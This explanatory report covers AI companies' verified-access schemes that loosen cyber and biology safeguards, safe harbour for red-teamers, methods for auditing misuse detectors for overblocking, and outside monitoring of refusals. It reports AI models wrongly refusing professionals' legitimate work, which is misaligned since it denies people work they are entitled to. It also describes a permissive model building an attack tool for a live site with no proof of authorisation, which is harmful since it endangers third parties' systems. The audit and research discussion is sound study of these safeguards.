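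Child abuse images are different, because the files are illegal whatever the purpose. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 a tool for detecting such images and support for law enforcement investigators. Such a tool could help independent developers check datasets before uploading them, if they can get access to it. Google says it scans files only when a user does something like backing them up to its servers. Russo would probably have kept his account if he had left NudeNet on his own computer, but he might never have learned what it contained.

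## Verified-access schemes: who gets in, on what proof and at what cost

Since it's often impossible to tell from a request who sent it, some AI companies now check professionals in advance and loosen the safeguards for those who pass. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's scheme as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Security workers have the most schemes open to them, biologists have fewer, and journalists and content moderators seem to have none.

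### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, all of which include the company's Mythos models, which the general public can't use. The programme had a single tier until October 2026.

Defense Access is for people who protect systems. It covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real, so the ransomware analyst would probably belong here. Organisations can apply, as can individuals such as independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and maintainers of open-source software. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number, and attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model,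 at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the authentication must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed. The number of users has no default limit, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

Red Team Access is for offensive work, including authorised penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, and they can give access to at most 75 people. The evidence depends on the applicant:

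- An in-house red team has to document its employer's security programme, for example with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. It also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provides testers' certifications, public work or a redacted test report.
- A testing firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.
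- A smaller firm with no such item needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

All applicants must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says reviews are currently taking longer because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get access to that tier while they wait.

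Specialized Access is for up to 25 people per organisation who test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target time for its reviews. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, so running a power grid is not enough to qualify for Specialized Access.

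Some uses are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so someone who tests the security of a DNA synthesis company could have Red Team Access and still set off the biology classifier.

A freelance penetration tester does Red Team work but, as an individual, can apply only for Defense Access. Setting up a company might help, but the small-firm route requires two certified testers, so a one-person company would need an accreditation or a CVE credit in its own name.

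### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the scheme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI now calls the access tiers Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Daybreak Red, for advanced security testing and vulnerability research.

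Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security. They also need a hardware security key, a small physical device used to confirm who is logging in. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, according to OpenAI. They can start the identity check only after meeting these requirements. The scheme isn't available in every region. People who fail may get another attempt, but support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it.

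Organisations fill in a form and then go through a business check run by Persona, an identity verification company. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that OpenAI then reviews whether the applicant is eligible and suitable. Red requires a separate approval and single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's account system. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires another approval. By default, an organisation can reach it through the API only from network addresses it has registered.

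Blue approval loosens the safeguards on only some models. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where reduced refusals require Red. Blue users also get the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra unless they belong to an organisation with Red approval. An independent researcher who buys the key, shows her passport and passes the check therefore still gets the same treatment as the general public on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI says it is working on bringing reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

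The type of work matters at least as much. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published the same day, reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication and chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red access, completed 95.0%.

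OpenAI says Blue removed the system-level safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all the remaining refusals must have come from the model itself. OpenAI had to train a different model to get rid of them. The test consists of work that Blue isn't meant for, so the refusals don't show that Blue is useless. OpenAI doesn't report how often Blue users get help with malware analysis, which would be more useful to know.

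| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Accreditations, certifications, test reports | Two weeks, currently longer |
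| Anthropic: Specialized | Offensive testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations | Authority to test such systems | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and hardware key, or business check | None given |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Organisations | Business check, separate approval, single sign-on | None given |

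### Biologists and clinicians

Anthropic's equivalent for biologists is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had enrolled the first participants. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use the model, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add more in the US and abroad. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life sciences researchers could apply. That page has no list of accepted credentials like the one for penetration testers, so a virologist can't easily tell whether she will qualify.

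Proof that someone is a scientist is not enough to get them access to Anthropic's best models for professional biology. In the same August announcement, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. A lab qualifies if its head proves that they are a principal investigator, or the equivalent, at an academic or non-profit institution. But these subscriptions left biologists and chemists on the weaker Opus models.

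OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers access to organisations. It requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected unauthorised access or misuse, and it bears the cost if a third party sues over use that breaks the terms. A university with a compliance office can probably meet these requirements more easily than a two-person start-up.

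OpenAI also has a smaller arrangement, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for select institutions that have service agreements with it. Institutions request access through their account representative. The program lets models give more detail in dual-use areas but still blocks content associated with weapons. OpenAI concedes in its description of the program that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

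The approved uses of OpenAI's biology scheme include clinical and public-health work, so a hospital might be able to apply on behalf of its doctors. That would verify the hospital, but not the doctors' medical licences. Some medical AI services do check individuals. OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, has used the National Provider Identifier, a number issued to US healthcare providers. This controls access to the product, which is different from loosening a misuse classifier. The number is also weak proof, because anyone can look up a doctor's number in a public registry.

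Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to run a scheme for journalists or content moderators. A reporter who analyses spyware might get Defense Access as an individual researcher, but it wouldn't help her with questions about a mass shooting. A moderator's employer has no obvious place to apply, even though it could easily confirm what its staff do.

### Four facts about a user

A company might want to establish four facts about someone who asks for dangerous help: who they are, what work they do, whether they have permission for this task, and what they intend to do with the answer. Most schemes check the first two and rely on promises or monitoring for the others.

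| Fact | Evidence that could support it | What the cyber schemes do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport, business registration | Check it before granting access |
| Profession | Certifications, published research, client references | Check it in varying depth, most thoroughly for Red Team Access |
| Authorisation for the task | Permission from the owner of the system | Mostly accept a general promise that the work is authorised |
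| Present intent | Nothing conclusive; behaviour over time helps | Monitor use and withdraw access afterwards |

Working in security does not by itself authorise someone to attack a particular system. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this difference with a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a web technology. By default, the system flagged the chat or the model declined. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The next request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered a safer check, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the address and tested it on a local server.

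The request contained no evidence that the user was allowed to attack that website. The more permissive model presumably helped because OpenAI had trained it on the assumption that customers with access to it can be trusted. That assumption may be reasonable, since those customers go through stronger verification. But a qualified penetration tester with permission to test one bank has no right to test another, and the model would help the same account with both.

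OpenAI's rules depend on facts that its checks don't establish. Its policy on cyber abuse forbids dual-use work that is malicious, unauthorised or beyond the permission granted. In the post with the demonstration, OpenAI wrote that it needs to be surer of each user's identity, targets and permission to broaden access responsibly.

Companies could check authorisation more directly in some cases. Anthropic already asks applicants who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run a command that proves they administer the cloud account, so that it can link the account to the programme. A similar check could prove that a tester controls a website, or that its owner has approved the test, before a model attacks it. This would help with many penetration tests but do little for malware analysis, where there is no system owner to ask.

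Intent is harder to verify because it can change after the check. A virologist who was harmless when she applied in March might be planning to cause harm in November, with the same valid degree. Working as a researcher also doesn't prove that the research has a safe purpose. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic cut off researchers over possible bioweapons work.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and clients

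Someone other than the person who passed the check may use an approved account. Hardware keys, single sign-on and short-lived API keys reduce this risk by making logins much harder to steal. They don't stop an approved employee from misusing her own account, and a background check helps only if she has already done something that shows up in it.

The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose, as an invented rate, that one approved user in 1,000 loses control of their account or misuses it each year. The chance of at least one such incident in a year would be 2.5% for an organisation with 25 users, 7% for one with 75 and 86% for one with 2,000. This is a good argument for Anthropic's seat limits, and for restricting the tier without a limit to less dangerous work. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies automatically to every user, including people who never do security work.

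When a firm works for clients, it involves another party that the AI company hasn't checked. Anthropic's approval covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty research. A penetration testing firm mostly works on other people's systems, so it needs additional approval for each service it sells. Anthropic is accepting applications for services where the firm's staff run the model and the client receives only a finished report. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic may remove firms from the programme if they serve clients without this additional approval.

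OpenAI's written rules are stricter. They exclude security services for outside customers from Daybreak and refer companies that do such work to a separate partner programme. Users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but this could confuse consultants, who have their clients' permission but test their systems as a paid service.

### Why approved users still get blocked

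Approved users often get no additional access until someone switches it on. An administrator has to do this for Anthropic's Enterprise and API accounts and in organisations that use OpenAI. Someone using OpenAI's Codex through a ChatGPT login then also has to turn on a setting that is off by default. A user who forgets will still get ordinary refusals and may conclude that verification was a waste of time.

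Administrative mistakes can also block people who were working normally. For Red Team and Specialized Access, Anthropic counts every organisation administrator as a user. If the total exceeds the limit, every workspace loses access until the organisation is back under it. A company already at a limit of 75 users could therefore cut off its whole red team by appointing one more administrator.

Other blocks are intentional because the request falls outside the user's tier. An analyst with Defense Access who asks for a new exploit may need Red Team Access, and her employer may not qualify for it. When OpenAI launched its scheme, it wrote that approved users still could not use its models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

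The remaining blocks are errors. Anthropic warns approved users that they may encounter refusals and classifier blocks even for work their tier allows, and says it is still reducing false positives. OpenAI says a message can still appear if a request seems too ambiguous to complete safely. It invites users to contact support when a clearly defensive request is blocked, but asks them not to include confidential data or exploit targets. That restriction is sensible for security, but it may exclude the details that would prove the request was defensive.

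### What verification costs the applicant

A researcher who works under a pseudonym because criminals or a government have threatened her has more to fear from handing over a passport than an employee of a large bank does. Businesses can submit company details, but an independent researcher has to submit her own. The AI companies respond that they need some way to establish who is responsible for an account. OpenAI also argues that verified identity and other "clear, objective criteria" are fairer than letting staff choose whom to trust.

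Approved users may also have to give up some privacy. Anthropic requires everyone in its cyber programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and by default it keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days. An organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work, but a freelancer who handles a client's stolen credentials probably has no such exemption. As a longer-term solution, Anthropic is phasing in a storage arrangement that lets customers keep the data themselves. OpenAI handles data retention separately, and neither Blue nor Red includes an exemption by default.

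Delays do the most harm during an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Even if Anthropic meets its two-day target, customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about another five business days after approval. Under OpenAI's security requirements, someone who is locked out and has to use a recovery key must wait 48 hours to get back into the account, and support staff can't shorten this. Defenders are therefore better off applying for access, switching it on and testing it before anything goes wrong, but a small hospital with no security team is unlikely to do so.

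Some people can't get access at all. OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions, though it says it may add more. Anthropic may turn an organisation down because of its legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the capabilities, or the risk that a government could compel access, according to an October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). These worries are legitimate when, for example, a company must hand its tools to an intelligence service on request. But they also mean that a defender with a clean record can lose access because of her government's laws.

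Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since they might pass the capabilities on. It consults the US government on every application for the highest tier, but members of Project Glasswing, its earlier programme for selected organisations, move into that tier without a new approval for current models. A foreign company could reasonably suspect that it faces a harder test than an American one that joined early, although Anthropic says it is working with the government to expand eligibility in the US and abroad.

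Anthropic and OpenAI both keep a lot of discretion over access. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Applicants it rejects can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI now also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, although it wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This criterion is subjective and hard for a beginner to meet, and a large security vendor will nearly always look better by it than a school's only IT worker.

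The companies can fairly reply that most defenders don't need to apply. Anthropic says its generally available models can review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. OpenAI offers to subsidise access for critical infrastructure, non-profits and open-source maintainers, and takes expressions of interest through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. The subsidies don't help people who fail the identity check.

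### What is known about results

The companies publish little that would show whether these schemes work. OpenAI has given the planned scale of its scheme, comments from satisfied partners and the completion rates from its August test. Anthropic has said it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Neither appears to have published how many people applied, what share it rejected, or how often approved users misused their access.

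Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how strong a signal approval is. In the invented example, where 1% of attackers held a credential, the benefit of exempting credential holders from blocks far outweighed the risk. If the true share were 20%, the risk would outweigh the benefit for dangerous requests. The number of known abuses would help, but only as a lower bound, because a careful insider may never be caught.

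Rejections matter as much as misuse in judging a verified-access scheme. A scheme could report no misuse because it admits only famous companies. Checking whether it also serves ordinary professionals would require approval rates and waiting times for freelancers, small firms and applicants from different countries.

The checks themselves can apparently fail. OpenAI said it had found a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told these users to reapply under its current requirements, without promising to restore their access. It didn't say how many people were affected, or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have been rejected.

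### Safe harbour for people who test AI models

The cyber schemes are for using a model to test other systems, so they don't cover red-teamers who want to attack the model itself. Approved users are still bound by the ordinary rules. Anthropic requires prior authorisation to bypass its safeguards and may suspend an account when it suspects a violation. A researcher who looks for jailbreaks without permission could lose the account she needs for her work, even if she intends to report everything she finds.

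In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research, and that the companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute because the companies choose who takes part. They proposed that a company should promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The company would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts, either by letting an independent body such as a university vouch for them, or by giving suspended researchers reasons and a fair appeal.

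Under this approach, the company judges a researcher by what she did with the model, whereas verified-access schemes such as Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program would judge her credentials before she starts. That suits graduate students and hobbyists, who may be good at finding flaws but have no certificate. An attacker can also claim to be a researcher once he is caught. Requiring researchers to report findings promptly partly solves this problem, because reporting is a costly signal. An honest researcher wants the company to fix the jailbreak anyway, while an attacker who reports it loses the use of it.

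Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since made similar commitments by signing the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which covers the most capable models. Signatories agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing a model and publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy. This protects evaluators whom a company has accepted, but it is much less clear that it protects someone who starts testing without asking.

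HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* in January 2026 for its customers to adopt. Companies that opt in agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised, take no legal action over it, and waive terms of service that would forbid it. The promise covers only systems that the company controls.

Neither commitment requires a company to turn off its classifiers, so a red-teamer who is safe from a lawsuit and a ban could still be unable to get the twenty test prompts she asked for.

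## How to audit a misuse detector for overblocking

Companies publish no error rate for any profession, and the people who complain in public are an unusual sample. An outside auditor could measure overblocking by sending a detector a representative sample of professional work and counting how much of it is wrongly blocked. The audit also has to measure how much misuse gets through, because otherwise a detector that blocked nothing would get a perfect score.

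### Choosing the people, the work and the unit

The auditor first writes down which professions the audit covers and which tasks count as their work. "Security researcher" is too broad, since the detector may treat someone who reads logs very differently from someone who writes exploits. The auditor might instead cover people who have done paid penetration testing in the past year, and list five tasks they do. The list must be final before testing starts, so that no one can drop tasks because their results are embarrassing.

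An audit should report overblocking by request, by task and by person, because these rates can differ widely. If a tester sends 30 requests to finish one job and a single block ruins it, her failure rate is about 3% by request and 100% by task.

The test requests should come from real jobs. Participants could record everything they would want to ask an AI model over two weeks, including help with tasks they did without one because they expected a refusal. If the auditor leaves those requests out, a detector will look better the more it has discouraged people from asking.

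A participant's consent isn't always enough, because a clinician's request may contain a patient's history and a tester's may describe a client's security flaws. A hospital could run the test on its own premises and send the auditor only the counts. Removing names from the requests should do little harm to the test, but attached files may be triggering the classifier, so removing them could ruin it.

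### Labelling requests without knowing the result

At least two experts from the relevant field then label each request. They shouldn't know whether the detector flagged it, since a reviewer who knows about a flag tends to find a reason for it. They also shouldn't see each other's labels.

The experts should judge whether each request is legitimate work and, separately, whether the company's published rules allow it. The auditor can then report how much overblocking comes from the classifier's mistakes and how much from the company's policy.

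Disagreement between experts is also an audit finding, and a simple percentage can understate it. Suppose two virologists label 1,000 requests. They agree that 930 are legitimate and 20 are harmful, but disagree about the other 50, with each calling a different 25 harmful. They agree 95% of the time, but two people who labelled at random in the same proportions would agree 91% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

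Counting those 50 requests can also change the error rate. If the detector blocked 10 of the 930 agreed cases and 25 of the 50 disputed ones, its error rate is 1.1% without the disputed requests and 3.6% if they all count as legitimate. The auditor should publish both figures.

### Changing one signal at a time

To find out whether a context signal helps, the auditor builds matched pairs, for example the same request with and without a signed authorisation letter. A third version with an irrelevant letter of similar length would show whether the detector reacts to the authorisation or to any extra document. The auditor should run all versions on the same day, because safeguards can change overnight. Each version should also run in a new conversation, because an earlier flag can affect later messages.

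Suppose an auditor tests 200 pairs and the detector treats both versions alike in 182 of them. In 14 pairs the detector stops only the version without the letter, and in 4 only the version with it. If the letter made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the letter helps, although it changed the result in the right direction in only 14 of the 200 pairs.

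The auditor should also test every signal with people playing attackers. These impostors get the same harmful goals and a fixed amount of time and money to imitate the signal, such as a minute for a typed job title or perhaps a day for a convincing project folder. They should be able to learn from failed attempts, as real attackers do. Accepting a signal is a bad fix if it halves the blocks on professionals but lets most impostors through. For this test, the auditor needs the company's permission or a safe-harbour promise that covers it, and a secure way to destroy any dangerous answers.

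An auditor should count the harmful requests that a classifier stops but the main model would have answered. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* points out that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing.

### Recording what happened

The four outcomes need separate columns in the auditor's records, and each is easy to miscount.

| Outcome | What identifies it | Likely mistake |
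|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The model's own text declines, and no classifier fired | Counting a useful answer with a warning in it as a refusal |
| Classifier block | An error message or a field naming the classifier | Confusing it with a software fault or a usage limit |
| Fallback | The name of the model that answered | Counting it as a success because the user got an answer |
| Account action | A warning, suspension or lost access | Stopping the test before enough flags have accumulated |

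An expert should also judge whether each answer would have let the person finish the task. The audit should count answers that leave out necessary details separately from both refusals and successes.

Account action is the hardest outcome to test because it may depend on weeks of activity. The auditor needs accounts that send a realistic mixture of work over a long period. Reusing one account for the whole test would make its activity unrealistic, because a real user is unlikely to send requests from several professions in one afternoon.

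### How many requests are enough

For a simple random sample, the number of benign requests needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,520 requests, from each group the audit reports on. An audit with 300 requests from each of five professions has about enough for an overall estimate, but its estimate for each profession will be rough.

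Higher error rates don't need a margin as narrow as half a percentage point. If a detector wrongly stops about 10% of virologists' requests, a sample of about 860 requests is enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points, which is precise enough to show that there is a problem.

Finding no false positives is weaker evidence than it looks. If a detector wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate requests, a sample of 300 would contain no false positives about 5% of the time. So a company that reports "no false positives in 300 tests" has roughly ruled out rates above 1%, but 0.9% is still possible. At that rate, a specialist who sends 30 requests a day would be stopped more than once a week on average.

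These calculations assume that the requests are independent, and requests from one person are not. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of requests per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's results) to 1 (identical). If 200 people contribute eight requests each and ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.4. The 1,600 requests give about as much information as 670 independent ones, and the margin of error around a 1% rate grows from about 0.5 to about 0.75 percentage points. Recruiting more people narrows the margin much more than collecting more requests from each person.

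Five rewordings of one request are not five independent requests, so the auditor should group them when calculating the margin of error. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* does this by resampling whole requests instead of their individual versions.

### Why flags and appeals make bad samples

A company may offer the auditor its flagged requests, which are already in a queue. Reviewing them shows what share of flags are correct, but not how much misuse the classifier missed, because missed requests were never flagged.

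Reading unflagged requests at random instead is impractical when misuse is rare. In the earlier base-rate example, which used invented traffic, the detector misses five malicious requests a day among about 995,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer would have to read about 450,000 unflagged requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five.

To better estimate how many malicious requests a detector misses, auditors can sample more heavily where misses are likely. They might read one in 10 unflagged requests that scored just below the threshold and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each malicious request found in the first group then counts as 10 requests, and each one in the second counts as 10,000. The estimate will still be unreliable if it depends on only one or two malicious requests from the second group. Auditors can avoid the search by planting known harmful requests, but this measures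 only how the detector handles the kinds of misuse they thought of.

Appeals data have a different bias. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts and 200 of the suspensions are mistakes. Of the 200 people wrongly suspended, 40 appeal and 30 win. Another 60 people, who were rightly suspended, appeal and lose. The true error rate is 20%, but the company reversed only 3% of its suspensions, and 30% of appeals succeeded. In Facebook's figures from 2020, appeals accounted for only about a tenth of the corrected removals, which suggests that successful appeals can greatly undercount mistakes in practice.

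An audit that relies on appeals can miss mistaken blocks, because some people have given up on the service and others would have to send the company confidential material to appeal. The remedy is to have experts review a random sample of all blocks and suspensions, whether or not anyone complained.

### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor tests a detector with 200 people from each of five groups, and each person contributes eight benign requests. The auditor counts model refusals, classifier blocks and fallbacks as errors.

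| Group | Share of benign traffic | Wrongly stopped, out of 1,600 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 97% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Clinicians | 1% | 14 | 0.9% |
| Journalists | 0.5% | 19 | 1.2% |
| Content moderators | 0.5% | 26 | 1.6% |
| Penetration testers | 1% | 208 | 13.0% |

The average error rate, weighted by traffic, is 0.46%, so the company could truthfully say that more than 99.5% of legitimate requests go through. But the error rate for penetration testers is 28 times the average. They send 1% of the benign requests and account for 29% of the errors. Even allowing for the fact that requests from the same person tend to be similar, their true rate is probably between 10% and 16%, which is far too high to be due to chance in sampling.

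The errors were also spread unevenly among the testers. The detector never stopped 110 testers and stopped 15 at least four times in eight requests. Of the 208 errors, 128 were fallbacks, 48 were classifier blocks and 32 were model refusals. A company that counted only blocks would report an error rate of only 3%. Testers with verified access had an error rate of 4%, compared with 16% for the others, so verification helped a lot but didn't eliminate the errors.

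The company then proposes two fixes. The detector could accept either a typed statement that the work is authorised or technical proof that the tester controls the target system. The auditor runs the benign requests again and adds 500 harmful requests from people playing impostors.

| Version | Testers' requests wrongly stopped | Impostors' requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 13% | 12% |
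| Typed statement accepted | 5% | 31% |
| Proof of control accepted | 8% | 13% |

An auditor who looked only at professionals would recommend the typed statement, even though it lets through 95 more harmful requests out of 500. Requiring proof of control over the target system helps testers less, but it lets through only five more harmful requests in the audit, a difference that could easily be chance. The auditor should recommend requiring proof of control and say that it does nothing for a malware analyst who has no target system.

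### What to publish

A useful audit report would contain at least the following:

- error rates by profession, language, region and access tier, with the number of people behind each rate
- the share of misuse missed at the same threshold, so that the company can't quote its error rate from a lenient setting and its catch rate from a strict one
- the time it took to restore access after a wrongful block or suspension, including cases still unresolved
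- the severity of the lost work, such as the hours spent on a workaround or a missed deadline
- changes in all these figures after each update

Testing every combination of user characteristics is impractical. Five professions, four languages, three regions and three access tiers make 180 groups, which would need about 274,000 requests at 1,520 per group. At the conventional 5% significance level, about nine of the 180 comparisons would also look unusual by chance. It makes more sense to choose a few combinations in advance, such as Spanish-speaking clinicians without verified access, and treat any other unusual result as a lead for the next audit.

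Restoration times are misleading if they leave out people who never regained access. If seven of ten people regain access within two days and the other three never do, "two days or less" describes only the seven. Outsiders can test part of this themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the account of an invented 13-year-old girl to report harmful content through OpenAI's EU form. According to its report, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company answered only one of the 20. That test was about missed harm, but an auditor could appeal known mistakes in the same way and time the replies.

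To measure changes, the auditor has to run the same requests after each update. The auditor should keep some of these requests secret, because a company that has the full set can train its classifier to pass. The auditor should also add new requests each time, since professional work changes.

### What outside monitoring has found

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, from October 2025, describes the closest thing to such repeated testing. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, such as gun policy and freedom of the press, and fixed the version of each page so that later edits would not affect the results. Every two weeks, their system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page, and posted the results on a public website. DeepSeek received the pages in both English and Chinese. The system also ran the pages through OpenAI's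 moderation tool, a separate classifier.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The researchers take this as confirming OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals, both models refused a little over 1% of the pages, so there may have been almost no improvement on sensitive topics. This is uncertain because GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of pages that were longer than one it had declined as too long, so length may not always have been the real reason for a refusal.

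The averages also hid large differences between topics. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on subjects sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Of the flags raised by OpenAI's moderation tool, 81.5% were for violence, including one on a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A newsroom that relied on the tool would see some ordinary obituaries flagged.

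The system found changes that no company had announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%. Each topic had at most ten or so pages, so these increases came from only a few pages, two for abortion and about four for Israel.

The researchers then sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused a control page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had repeated that page in the regular test, so a single attempt can miss a refusal that happens most of the time. The repeats show that the abortion refusals weren't a fluke, but the researchers had no similar repeats from before the rise, so the evidence that refusals increased is weaker than the evidence that they occur.

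Running the three models every week for a year would cost an estimated $11,180 to $14,300, and repeating everything 100 times would raise that to more than $1 million. An auditor could save most of the money by repeating only the requests that gave different results on different dates. Audits also take staff time. The researchers identified refusals with lists of phrases, and needed an almost entirely new list when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. They left out answers that silently replaced or shortened the text, and newer models increasingly give such answers.

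Repeating an encyclopedia page is also very different from professional work, because it tests one kind of mention and involves no job, project or account history. The researchers couldn't test the ChatGPT website through the developer interface, so they estimated what its users would experience by combining the moderation tool with the model. Outsiders can't see the threshold, the volume of real requests or the share of misuse that gets through. They also can't tell whether a result changed because of a new policy, a software update or random variation. A full audit therefore needs the company's cooperation, or a law that makes it cooperate.

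### What European law can require

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires versions of several things an auditor would want. Companies it covers must report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Services that host users' content must give reasons when they restrict the content or suspend an account, and online platforms must offer a way to complain and accept out-of-court dispute settlement. But lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for material that users post. The rules fit account bans well, but they fit refused answers badly, because the company hasn't removed anything the user published, and fallbacks even worse.

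The duty on error rates has produced little in OpenAI's reports. In the relevant section of its report for 2024, OpenAI cites a 42% improvement on an internal test of its moderation model. It doesn't give the starting point or an error rate, so the reader can't tell whether the model wrongly flags one item in 50 or one in 5,000. The report lists terminating accounts and disabling shared links among the actions for ChatGPT, but not declining to answer. It says that human reviewers usually make the individual decisions that can lead to a termination, and that they also handle appeals.

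OpenAI's transparency report for 2025 covers ChatGPT's chat and search functions. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service, and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. The suspension figures could therefore be far from the number of people who lost access.

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules for such services, which include a duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that these services face independent compliance audits every year and that regulators can make them disclose data. They also report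 more often. Google, for example, publishes figures for its designated services twice a year.

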